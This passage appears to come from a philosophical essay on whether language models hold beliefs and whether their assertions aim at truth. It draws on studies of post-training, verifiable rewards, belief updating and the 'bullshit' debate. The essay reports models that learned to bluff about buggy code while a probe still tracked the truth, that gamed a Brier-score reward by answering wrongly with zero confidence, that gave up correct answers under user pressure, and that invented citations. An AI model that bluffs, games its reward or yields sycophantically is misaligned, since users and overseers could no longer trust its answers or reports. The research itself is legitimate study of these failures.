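Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt. They gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was nearly always wrong, and they ordered such claims the same way as their post-trained versions in 196 of 200 comparisons. Much of this deference had little to do with trust, since merely mentioning an alternative answer, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of a professor's statement. Post-training multiplied the margin by which models favored their own answers by between two and twenty,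 while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four tests. A post-trained model therefore switches less often even when a claim influences it just as much, and it holds on to its wrong answers as firmly as to its right ones.

When a user objected without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. If the user named another answer, several post-trained models abandoned the answers they were most confident in almost as often as those they were least confident in. In one model family, the version taken straight after supervised fine-tuning gave way most often, and preference training reduced the tendency. A possible explanation is that the assistant in the fine-tuning examples usually apologises when a user corrects it.

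The base models in Yang and colleagues' study seem to contradict this, since they abandoned correct answers in 59–78% of cases. But the rebuttals eventually included reasons and citations, which a base model may treat as further evidence about how the text will continue.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers replace the rater with a program that compares the answer with a stored one, runs code against tests, or checks every step of a formal proof. The reward then doesn't depend on whether the answer is likeable.

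Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the effect of tying a reward to the truth. They gave a small model logic puzzles that asked whether a goal followed from some facts and rules. To show that it didn't, the model had to list everything that did follow. In some runs, a checker rewarded this answer only if the list was right. In others, a lottery rewarded it at random, as often as the model's lists had been right before training. The two rewards had the same average value at the start, but the model's lists improved only with the checker.

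This matters for the selected-effect theory, on which a state has a function only if it persists because of what it did. Training with the checker favored whatever made lists correct, while training with the lottery did not, because it rewarded correct lists no more than incorrect ones. If any form of post-training can give a mechanism the function of getting things right, training with a checker should.

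An answer key is a weaker check, because training preserves whatever matches the key, including the key's mistakes.

### Paying a model to admit ignorance

The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers on tests can also serve as a reward in training. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ (the Greek letter lambda), answering pays only when the model's chance of being right is greater than λ/(1 + λ). So guessing always pays if λ = 0, stops paying at 50% confidence if λ = 1, and stops paying at 75% if λ = 3:

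| Chance of being right | Average reward, λ = 0 | Average reward, λ = 1 | Average reward, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with λ = 1 and compared this with a reward that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions, without any documents to consult:

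| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released version | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Reward that treats "I don't know" as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward with λ = 1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The model trained with λ = 1 answered about 52% of questions, down from 85%, but its right answers stayed at 31% of all questions. Had it skipped questions at random, they would have fallen to about 19%, so it must have skipped mostly questions that it would have got wrong. When the model had documents to consult, errors on one of the four sets of questions fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

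Other ways of training for factual accuracy did worse. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers raised the share of wrong answers to 75.2%, because the model learned from the examples to always give an answer. Wei and colleagues also tried an older method, in which they sampled 256 answers to each training question and made "I don't know" the example answer where none was right. This cut errors to 33.5%, but right answers fell to 19.9%, so the model had also learned to decline questions it could have answered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

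Developers could instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, but this can also reward wrong answers. Suppose a model has a chance c of being right, reports c as its confidence, and gets a higher reward for a lower Brier score. Its expected Brier score is c(1 − c), which is 0.24 when c = 0.6. The score is 0 when c = 0, so the model can get the highest reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

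Owens argued that a believer who only wanted to avoid error could succeed by believing nothing. Something similar seems to have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where training a model on the Brier score alone reduced its accuracy from 31% to under 1%, with almost perfect calibration. Rewarding only correctness gave 44% accuracy and severe overconfidence, while the best combined reward gave 72% accuracy and only slight overconfidence.

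A model that abstains more isn't always consulting its own estimate of the truth. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave 12 versions of small open models factual questions and a scoring rule of the kind that Kalai and colleagues propose. With the threshold at 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Once that line was added, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. The models hardly adjusted to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right, so most of their abstentions were a response to the wording. Larger models do better. The four leading systems that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

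### What a checker leaves out

Programs can check only some claims. They cannot test whether a treaty was wise or a patient's symptoms are worrying, so developers have to rely on raters or other models for such questions.

Even in programming, a test can prove that code is wrong but not that it is right. Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether short Python functions were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and earn r by giving an input on which the function failed, or answer "correct" and earn b without any check. A model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy function correct, and it would always earn b. If the model finds a bug with probability p, looking for one earns more on average only when p × r is greater than b. One of the models started with p = 0.735, so with r = 1 it would earn more on average by bluffing if b were 0.8, and by looking for the bug if b were 0.6.

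The prediction mostly held for the programs, the logic puzzles and a version with school mathematics. No run that began with p × r above b ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, but most runs that began with p × r well below b did. Some that began slightly below b avoided this because the model got better at finding valid answers before bluffing became dominant. But r can also be too high. When p × r was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

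An answer can also pass a check for the wrong reason. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which matches the answer key. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses what the person asked.

Training on checkable questions may not make a model more independent of its users on other questions. The last training stage for OLMo 3, one of Yang and colleagues' models, rewarded correct answers to checkable questions. During that stage, the model's rate of agreement with users' opinions on philosophy, politics and language research rose from 82% to 94%.

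### Written principles and stated purposes

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both documents describe how the company wants its models to behave, which includes being honest and conveying how uncertain they are. Developers have to turn these documents into training before they affect what is rewarded, for instance by having a model judge which answers fit the principles, or through character training of the kind that Sturgeon and colleagues used for Darwin.

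Sharma and colleagues tested how much an instruction can improve a reward model's choices. They had a model write thousands of sycophantic replies to each misconception and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply still endorsed the mistake about 75% of the time. A reward model that always recognised the truth would have cut this only to about 25%, because some sets of replies contained few or no corrections. Putting a request for truthful answers before the reward model's input improved its choices, but such a request can't help when the reward model makes the same mistake.

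Calibration is even harder to judge from single answers. If a chatbot says it is 70% sure, a judge would need many such answers, together with the facts, to see whether about 70% of them were true. Without these, the judge can reward an answer only for sounding careful.

The purpose that developers write down might still matter in another way. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that training on text chosen because it is true could give a model's states the job of being true. If the purpose behind choosing the text can do this, perhaps a company's published commitment to honesty can do it in post-training. The paper distinguishes a toaster, to which no standard of rationality applies, from a person with contradictory beliefs, who falls short of a standard that does apply. If a stated purpose is enough, a sycophantic chatbot, like that person,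 falls short of a standard that applies to it.

But a stated purpose can conflict with what the training rewards. A school may announce that its exams test understanding and then give marks for neat handwriting. The announcement gives people grounds to complain, but pupils still learn to write neatly. Similarly, if raters reward agreement, training strengthens the states that help a chatbot agree, whatever the company's document says.

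On the selected-effect theory, a purpose can give a state its function only by affecting which states survive. For example, when a company withdraws one version of a chatbot because it flatters people and keeps another that corrects them, the company's purpose affects which version goes on being copied. This is a reason to say that the surviving chatbot's answers are supposed to be true. It is a weaker reason to say that any particular state inside the chatbot is supposed to be true, because the company judged the chatbot as a whole.

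### New states, or new answers from old ones

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user who insists that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Post-training may have changed how the network represents the Wall, or only what the chatbot says about it. If it changed only what the chatbot says, the network could still have a state whose function is to be true, even though its replies are sycophantic.

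Several results suggest that much of what post-training changes is the model's answers. Training taught one of Bottman and Oblomkov's models to bluff about the easier logic puzzles, but a probe they had fitted before the training could still read the right answer from the activations. Yao and colleagues found that post-training mostly preserved the order in which a base model ranked its sources. Joshi and colleagues' training on truthful answers improved a chatbot's answers about unrelated facts, which it can hardly have learned from the training. Some of the extra confidence may also be only in the output. Moon cites earlier research in which models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a single number that sets how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens.

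Other results point to changes inside the model. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truths became worse at detecting sycophantic answers after post-training, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that some harmful fine-tuning moved false statements toward the "true" end of their scale. Post-training can also make a model better at a task. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only answers with valid proofs or lists, the success rate p on the easier puzzles rose from 0.77 to 0.86.

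These results are compatible, since post-training can improve some abilities and alter some representations while leaving others unchanged. The bluffing model is the most interesting case for the question of belief because something in its activations still tracks the truth about the puzzles but no longer determines its answer. That state therefore does poorly on Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition. If earlier training gave the state the function of being accurate, it may keep that function for a while, much as the eyes of fish that have recently moved into a dark cave are still for seeing. But the reward for bluffing does nothing to keep the state accurate. Some of the runs lasted only 160 steps, and in a much longer run the state might decay, as the eyes of cave fish do over many generations.

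## Correction by new evidence

If the model of 1982 blames stress for ulcers, a user can paste in Marshall and Warren's report on the bacterium. On the teleological reading, people revise or give up a belief when the evidence turns against it, so a model that believes the stress theory should become less sure of it. A model could do this within one conversation or during training.

### Inherited correction and live correction

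Doctors once blamed scurvy on damp sea air, but they had corrected their textbooks long before 1982. A model trained on the textbooks of that year would attribute scurvy to a lack of vitamin C without having checked anything. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) calls an output *answerable* to the facts if a mismatch with them can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. The scurvy answer has *derivative*, or inherited, answerability because people had already corrected the text that shaped it. *Live* answerability requires a current route by which a new mismatch can affect the output. Reynolds accepts that a model's states may be about the world, but a state can be about ulcers, for example, even if nothing would correct it if it were wrong.

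A model inherits answerability to the facts only if its training text reflects corrections that people made by checking claims against the facts. A large body of propaganda also shows signs of revision, but its writers revised it to please an audience or a party.

Live answerability isn't yet *corrective control*, the ability of a model, with its tools and checkers, to detect and repair a fresh error through a live source of evidence. Reynolds gives five conditions for it, which a model that writes and runs computer code can illustrate:

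- **Target access:** The relevant facts reach the system. Running the code reveals what it really does.
- **Detectability:** The system can register a mismatch. A test compares the code's result with the expected one.
- **Independent checking:** The check doesn't just repeat the original mistake. If the model misunderstood the task and wrote the test too, the faulty code may pass.
- **Attribution:** The mismatch is specific enough to guide a repair. An error message identifies the function that failed.
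- **Effective uptake:** The system can make a change in time, and the change is an improvement.

If a thermometer's monitor raises correct alarms but everybody ignores them, the thermometer meets the first four conditions but not the last. Independence is easy to overlook when one language model checks another. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. A checker that would make 80 of the same errors can catch at most 20 of them, while a checker that would make only 10 can catch up to 90, even if both checkers are equally accurate overall.

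Each source of evidence should then help with some tasks and not others:

| Source of evidence | Where it should help | Where it should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling several answers and keeping the most common | Slips that make a model contradict itself | Facts that the model never learned |
| Retrieving documents | Recent events, obscure facts, exact quotations | Questions that need a new observation |
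| Running code | Programs and calculations | Errors that the tests miss |
| Images and other sensor data | Recognising what is in front of the camera | Calibrated measurement, or the effects of an action |
| People's ratings during training | Conversational manner, and accuracy where raters check the facts | Claims that raters judge by impression |
| Results of actions, or expert review | Tasks where failure shows quickly | Tasks where feedback is late or sparse |

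Reynolds hasn't tested these predictions on real systems. He proposes giving a medical chatbot either a document search or a measuring tool. The search should help mainly with questions about treatment guidelines, and the tool mainly with questions about a particular patient's condition. If the search helped equally with both, that would be evidence against his distinction between routes. But a simpler theory, that models do better when they have relevant information, predicts the same pattern. He therefore accepts the harder standard of describing the routes in advance and then predicting results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than the simpler theory can.

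Corrections within a conversation usually don't last. A chatbot that reads Marshall and Warren's report may change its answer about ulcers, but the next user will get the old answer unless the developers have given the chatbot a memory that carries over. The chatbot may still have revised something in the first conversation. A man with severe amnesia who sees that it's raining, takes an umbrella and forgets the rain ten minutes later did change his mind about the weather. But neither he nor the chatbot can permanently correct older mistakes.

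Training can make lasting corrections. Pretraining corrects a model only toward the text it is trained on. But Reynolds thinks that while a program that checks proofs or runs code supplies the rewards, the training process can have corrective control over the claims the program covers. Once training stops, the model keeps only the results. It may have learned arithmetic very well this way, but it still can't tell whether a figure in today's accounts is correct.

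### Taking back a wrong answer

Sometimes the evidence against an answer is already in the model. Yang and Jia asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as who is a politician born in New York City, and kept the wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but, in a separate conversation, correctly say that she was born in Chicago. Yang and Jia then put the wrong answer into the model's side of a conversation and let the model continue, to see whether it would retract the answer unprompted. They ran the same test with questions asking for the child of a little-known parent.

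| Model | Wrong answers taken back, two-condition questions | Wrong answers taken back, questions about children |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 3% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13% | 2% |

When the models took an answer back, they were right to do so in 77% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. So they could correct themselves but rarely did. To find out why, the researchers trained a probe on 2,400 right and wrong answers to ordinary trivia and science questions. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at separating right from wrong but much better at predicting which answers a model would take back. The models seemed to hold on to wrong answers because their activations at that moment represented those answers as right.

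When the researchers then pushed the activations at the last token of the answer toward "wrong", all three models withdrew more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones. When they pushed toward "right", the models withdrew almost none. In a variant with Llama, they added the word "is" after the answer so that the model had to keep writing. Pushing toward "wrong" then made it withdraw 97% of its wrong answers to the two-condition questions, but about half of the answers it withdrew were correct. The signal controls whether the model corrects itself, but changing it doesn't make the corrections more accurate.

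Fine-tuning on examples that confirmed right answers and rejected wrong ones improved Llama's accuracy. It then rejected 85% of its wrong answers to the two-condition questions, and 78% of its rejections were correct. The internal signal also matched the facts better, and the old direction still controlled the answers.

For a teleologist, this is mixed evidence. The models have a state that works somewhat like a judgment of their own answers, and it controls what they write next. But it didn't respond to information the model could have produced about Hillary Clinton's birthplace. People who answer a quiz question too quickly make the same mistake, and most of them correct it when they stop to think. The study left out models trained to reason at length, which often write remarks like "Wait, no" partway through their reasoning.

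### What a rational change of mind looks like

Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that a patient has an infection, and she is waiting for a test. She thinks there is an even chance that the result will make her 90% sure or only 50% sure. On average, she expects to be as sure as she is now:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

If someone expected new evidence to leave her 80% sure on average, she would already have a reason to be 80% sure. Mathematicians call this match between current and expected future confidence the *martingale property*. Her confidence can still change, but she shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average.

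He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this to test six language models. The models reasoned step by step about future events, about opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and about whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model read the reasoning and estimated how confident it sounded at each stage. The researchers then fitted a line:

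change in confidence = M × earlier confidence + constant

For a rational reasoner, M should be zero. If M is positive, the model's confidence in claims it already favoured tends to rise relative to its confidence in those it doubted, a pattern called *belief entrenchment*. M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for the forum's opinions. With an M of 0.10, if a model starts out 40 points more confident in one claim than in another, the gap widens by an average of 4 points at each step. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the average.

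Entrenchment needn't be a mistake if a model's first estimates are too cautious, because it should then become more confident as it reasons. But in forecasting, the combinations with an M further from zero also had worse Brier scores, and at an M of about 0.04 they did worse than always answering 50%. This is only a correlation across combinations, but it is evidence against the explanation that the models started out too cautious. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, had a positive M in all nine of its combinations, though the researchers say they haven't studied such models systematically.

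Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite tendency in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. They had five leading models plan experiments on proteins, catalysts and chemical reactions. After each round, the models received results from existing datasets and chose what to try next. Another model read more than 13,000 passages of their reasoning and estimated the probability that the planner gave to each ingredient being in the best combination. M was negative in every dataset analysed this way, so the models moved away from their earlier views further than the data justified. The biggest shift usually came after the first results.

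Akke and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the earlier test. Suppose a reasoner is perfectly rational, but we measure her earlier confidence with random error. When the error makes it look too high, her next change will look like a fall, and when it makes it look too low, like a rise. If V is the true variance of her earlier confidence across questions and v is the variance of the error, the line will have the slope:

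M = −v / (V + v)

With V = 0.04 and v = 0.01, M is −0.2, and a rational person appears to overreact. This error can't explain the positive scores He and colleagues found, because it pushes M down. Akke and colleagues still found overreaction after correcting for the error.

They also compared how far beliefs moved with how much uncertainty the data removed. For a yes-or-no question, we can measure movement by the square of the change in confidence, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). The doctor's confidence will change by 0.2 either way, so the movement is 0.04. Her uncertainty is 0.21 now and will be 0.09 or 0.25 after the test, an average of 0.17, so on average it also falls by 0.04. Movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average for any rational reasoner, but the models' beliefs moved further than the fall in uncertainty could justify.

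The studies differ in models and tasks, but the most natural explanation is that the first gave the models no new information, while the second gave them noisy new results in every round. A model may become more confident in its view when it reasons alone, but give too much weight to whatever it is shown. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a similar case, in which researchers showed a model 25 facts for and 25 against a claim it had strongly favoured. Its confidence fell to 0.51, whereas a formal calculation that combined its earlier view with the evidence gave 0.74.

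### Calculating the update

Models can do much better when they work out the update explicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein classes and experiments with a set probability for each result, so they could calculate exactly how confident a rational investigator would be after every experiment. Models generally violated Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities, but with modern reasoning they could find the exact answer and stay consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they approximated answers for which no exact formula exists. Some of this ability may come from pretraining. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable base models in five families updated more consistently with the rule.

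Getting the right number isn't quite the same as having a well-regulated belief, because a person can read a number off a calculator without being any surer of anything. The difference shows in how the person responds to new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Future* that someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the first should move to 60% and the second to only about 51%.

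They measured how many new tosses a model's opinion was worth. They gave a model a record of past tosses with a proportion π of heads, added m new tosses with a proportion κ, and fitted:

new estimate = c + a × π + S × κ

The weight of the old opinion is then w = m × a/S. For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, m is 16, a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, so w is 64. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight of the 64 old tosses ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them one by one, and from 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also changed with the wording of the question.

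The researchers propose that these models keep no count of their evidence and estimate its strength afresh from the text each time. In two small models, they changed the activations so that the model gave the answer it would have given after a different record of tosses. Sixteen new tosses removed most of this planted opinion, but a passage about a town library left it in place. A third, larger model kept the planted opinion about as well as one it had formed naturally. When models reasoned first, they wrote down the old totals and added the new ones, and the 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67, whether given as totals or as a full list. Among the newest commercial systems, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55–73% of the weight it gave the full list. People often remember how sure they were after forgetting their evidence, but these models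 seem to need the evidence, or a note of it, in the text.

### Documents that contradict what a model has learned

When a document contradicts a fact that the model learned in training, a rational reader would ask how reliable the document is. The false claims that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues put to two models all contradicted facts that the models got right when nobody contradicted them. The researchers' score is the proportion of places in the model's activations from which they could decode the true answer, minus the proportion for the false one. A negative score therefore means that the false answer dominated. The median scores were:

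| What the prompt contained | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, mentioned but not asserted | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, asserted without a source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, from the *Encyclopedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
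| The same, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Both models gave more weight to the *Britannica* than to Reddit, as a sensible reader would. But the difference between the sources was small compared with the effect of asserting the false answer at all, and a claim with no source was nearly as effective as one from the *Britannica*. In both models, changing the instruction moved the score more than changing the source did, so if the score measures something like belief, that belief responds to instructions at least as readily as to evidence.

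### Giving way to a user

A chatbot that changes its answer because a user objects may be responding to evidence. People object to wrong answers more often than to right ones, so an objection is some reason for doubt. Let h be the claim that the chatbot's answer is right and E the user's objection. Bayes' rule gives:

P(h | E) = P(E | h) × P(h) / [P(E | h) × P(h) + P(E | not h) × P(not h)]

Suppose the chatbot is 90% sure of its answer:

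| Who objects | Objects to right answers | Objects to wrong answers | Confidence after the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who objects to everything half the time | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| An ordinary user | 30% | 60% | 82% |
| A specialist | 5% | 90% | 33% |

It can be rational for a chatbot to revise its answer when a specialist disagrees without giving a reason, but usually not when an ordinary user does. Repeating an objection adds almost no evidence, because someone who has objected once would probably object again whether or not the chatbot was right. A chatbot that keeps its answer after the first "Are you sure?" but changes it after the fourth is therefore probably yielding to pressure.

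*BASIL* (2025) describes a way to test for sycophancy using Bayes' rule. It asks a model for the probability of a claim, the probability of the new information if the claim is true and if it is false, and the probability of the claim given that information. It then compares the last answer with the one Bayes' rule implies from the others. This distinguishes a model that gives in too easily from one that has reason to trust the user. However, it can't show whether the model's estimate of the user's reliability is reasonable. A model that gives every user the credibility of a specialist would pass while agreeing with nearly everyone.

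Compared with an ideal reasoner, models seem to overreact to disagreement in particular. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a model received advice that supported or opposed its first answer. Opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, and supporting advice only 1.095 times as much. If the model had merely overrated its advisers, it should have overreacted to both.

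An objection, like post-training, can change only what a chatbot says, or it can also change the underlying state. Suppose a chatbot gives in to an objection about the Great Wall, later lists the Wall among things visible from the Moon, and has activations that now represent the claim as true. It has then changed its mind for a bad reason. On a strict version of the teleological reading, a state that pressure can change this way isn't a belief. But the man with the persistent cough believes he's healthy, even though he believes it because he wants it to be true. A reading loose enough to include his belief would also include the chatbot's, provided that better evidence could still change it back.

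## Whether a model's assertions aim at truth

Whether a model's assertions aim at truth is a separate question from whether its internal states do. A chatbot can give in to a user's false claim while a state inside it still marks the claim as false, in which case its assertion is mistaken but the state isn't. Similarly, a liar can have a true belief and make a false assertion. A railway station's departure board has no beliefs, but its messages are usually right, and passengers complain when they aren't.

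### Norms for assertion

Philosophers have proposed norms for assertion that resemble those for belief:

- **Truth norm:** Assert p only if p is true.
- **Knowledge norm:** Assert p only if you know p.

Both norms only limit what people may say, and neither requires them to state every truth. They disagree about guesses that turn out to be true. Suppose Ben tells Ann that her lottery ticket has lost. The draw has taken place, but neither of them has heard the result, and he is relying only on the million-to-one odds against her. He is almost certainly right, yet Ann could fairly complain when she learns that he had nothing else to go on. Timothy Williamson, who defends the knowledge norm, thinks her complaint is fair because Ben didn't know that the ticket had lost. Defenders of the truth norm can answer that Ben's assertion was fine in itself but misleading, because people who say such things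 usually have inside information.

A chatbot that correctly guesses a stranger's birthday complies with the truth norm but not the knowledge norm. If knowing something requires believing it, a chatbot without beliefs could never comply with the knowledge norm, even when it gives the boiling point of water. An example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey suggests that the knowledge norm is too strict. A teacher's faith prevents her from believing in evolution, but she sees that the evidence supports it and teaches it to her class. Lackey thinks the teacher's assertions are proper. If so, a speaker needs good grounds for what she says more than she needs to believe it, and a system without beliefs might have something like good grounds.

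### Frankfurt's bullshitter and ChatGPT

Some speakers don't try to comply with any of these norms, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called what they say "bullshit". A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, but a student who bluffs through a seminar without having done the reading doesn't care whether his remarks are true, as long as he sounds informed. The bullshitter misleads people about what he is up to, but what he says "need not be false", as Frankfurt explains in a passage reprinted in the Language Log post *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

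In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and they distinguish two kinds:

- **Soft bullshit** involves no intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to.
- **Hard bullshit** does involve that intention, as the student's remarks do.

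They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, for the following reasons:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, then it doesn't intend to say what is true.
3. If it does, its intentions reflect its design, and its makers designed it to produce text that looks as though a person wrote it, whether or not the text is true.
4. So in either case ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of what it writes.

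ChatGPT will often be right, because it produces likely sentences and people are right more often than chance. Hicks and his colleagues don't think this matters, because good bullshit usually contains some truth. They also object to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations", because a hallucination is a faulty perception, and a chatbot doesn't perceive anything and produces its false sentences in the same way as its true ones.

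The stronger charge, that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, depends on whether ChatGPT has something like intentions. Hicks and his colleagues suggest that training resembles artificial selection and could give ChatGPT the function of passing for an ordinary conversation partner. It would then be misleading people about what it is. They admit that this argument relies on controversial views about minds. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they add, there may still be a bullshitter, such as a student who hands in an essay it wrote.

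Step 2 would also make a departure board's messages bullshit, since the board has no intentions either and so doesn't intend to say what is true. But nobody would call those messages bullshit. Hicks and his colleagues answer a similar worry about rocks by pointing out that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and seems to be speaking. But a departure board produces text too. Its messages aren't bullshit because the railway designed it to show the right times. The argument therefore depends on the claim in step 3 about what ChatGPT's makers designed it to do.

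### Models rewarded for being right

Step 3 is a fair description of pretraining, but it is much less accurate for a model that developers have also rewarded for correct sums, working code or valid proofs. In 2024 Hicks and his colleagues mentioned OpenAI's plans to train models in step-by-step reasoning, but doubted that this would completely solve the problem. They also thought that access to a database wouldn't help much, because a model would use what it found only to make its text more convincing. That is a good objection to a model that hasn't been trained to use the database well. But if the training rewards answers for agreeing with reliable records, the model's makers have designed it to get things right, much as the railway designed its board.

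The charge of bullshit fits a chatbot better than a base model when raters judge the chatbot's answers by impression, because training then rewards it for seeming right to the reader, which is roughly what the bluffing student is after. So a single chatbot could produce bullshit when it praises a user's poem but not when it adds up her expenses.

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan made a related point in a 2025 reply. Wyatt reports three of their objections in *Output first*, a talk on the debate. Models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. A human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, while it is doubtful whether a model could care about anything. And if everything a model writes is bullshit, we can't use the word to tell its bad answers from its good ones. Gunkel and Coghlan therefore think we should judge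 the output by its own faults, such as falsity, exaggeration or shallowness, not by the process that produced it.

Wyatt illustrates the last objection with two requests. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on theories of truth, and it lists five that don't exist. He asks Claude to review his draft, and it finds real flaws that he had missed. Only the list seems to be bullshit. He proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. On this definition, a model can be a bullshitter in some contexts and not in others.

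Wyatt's definition sorts the two answers correctly, but it no longer has much to do with aiming at truth. The careful witness who mistook a green car for a blue one didn't help the court, so the definition would seem to count her honest testimony as bullshit. A wild guess that sent the police to the right house wouldn't count as bullshit, because it furthered their inquiry. Yet only the witness was trying to say what was true.

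Other replies concern the word "bullshit" itself. Tigard's *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025) asks what it means to call bullshit on an AI program and when doing so is a good idea. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* argues that the charge misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral. Frankfurt blamed bullshitters for their carelessness, and blame makes little sense if a chatbot can't be careless. But Hicks and his colleagues could drop the blame and keep the claim that ChatGPT's sentences don't aim at truth.

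### Whether the sentences mean anything

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) rejects an assumption shared by everyone else in this dispute, that a chatbot's sentences mean something. It argues that a sentence has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. If the argument is right, a chatbot's sentences are neither true nor false, and no norm of assertion applies to them.

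Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is Sita, who sees something in the window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the same is true of all words, since any string of sounds could belong to many possible languages, and something has to settle which one the speaker is using.

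They don't require speakers to think about any of this. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and that the first explains why she said "bat". They think a language model lacks even this, because its tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, training teaches it only which tokens follow which, and it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word means the animal or the equipment.

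The point about "bat" is weak. A transformer starts with the same numbers for the word each time, but attention soon gives "bat" different activations after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. If those activations explain why the model goes on to mention insects, they play much the same role as Sita's concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that nothing makes the activations be *about* animals, since many interpretations would fit the same numbers. Their conclusion then depends on whether training can give a model's states a subject matter, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it sometimes can.

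The main objection to their argument is that words get their reference from the community that uses them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. Her claim is still about Peano because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. A language model also learns the name from text in which people use it for Peano, so its sentences can be about him too.

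Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the philosopher Saul Kripke's condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as those she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she no longer refers to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must amount to little more than taking part in a community's language, and that nobody has clearly shown that a language model can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye insist that cases like "bat" require a more specific intention.

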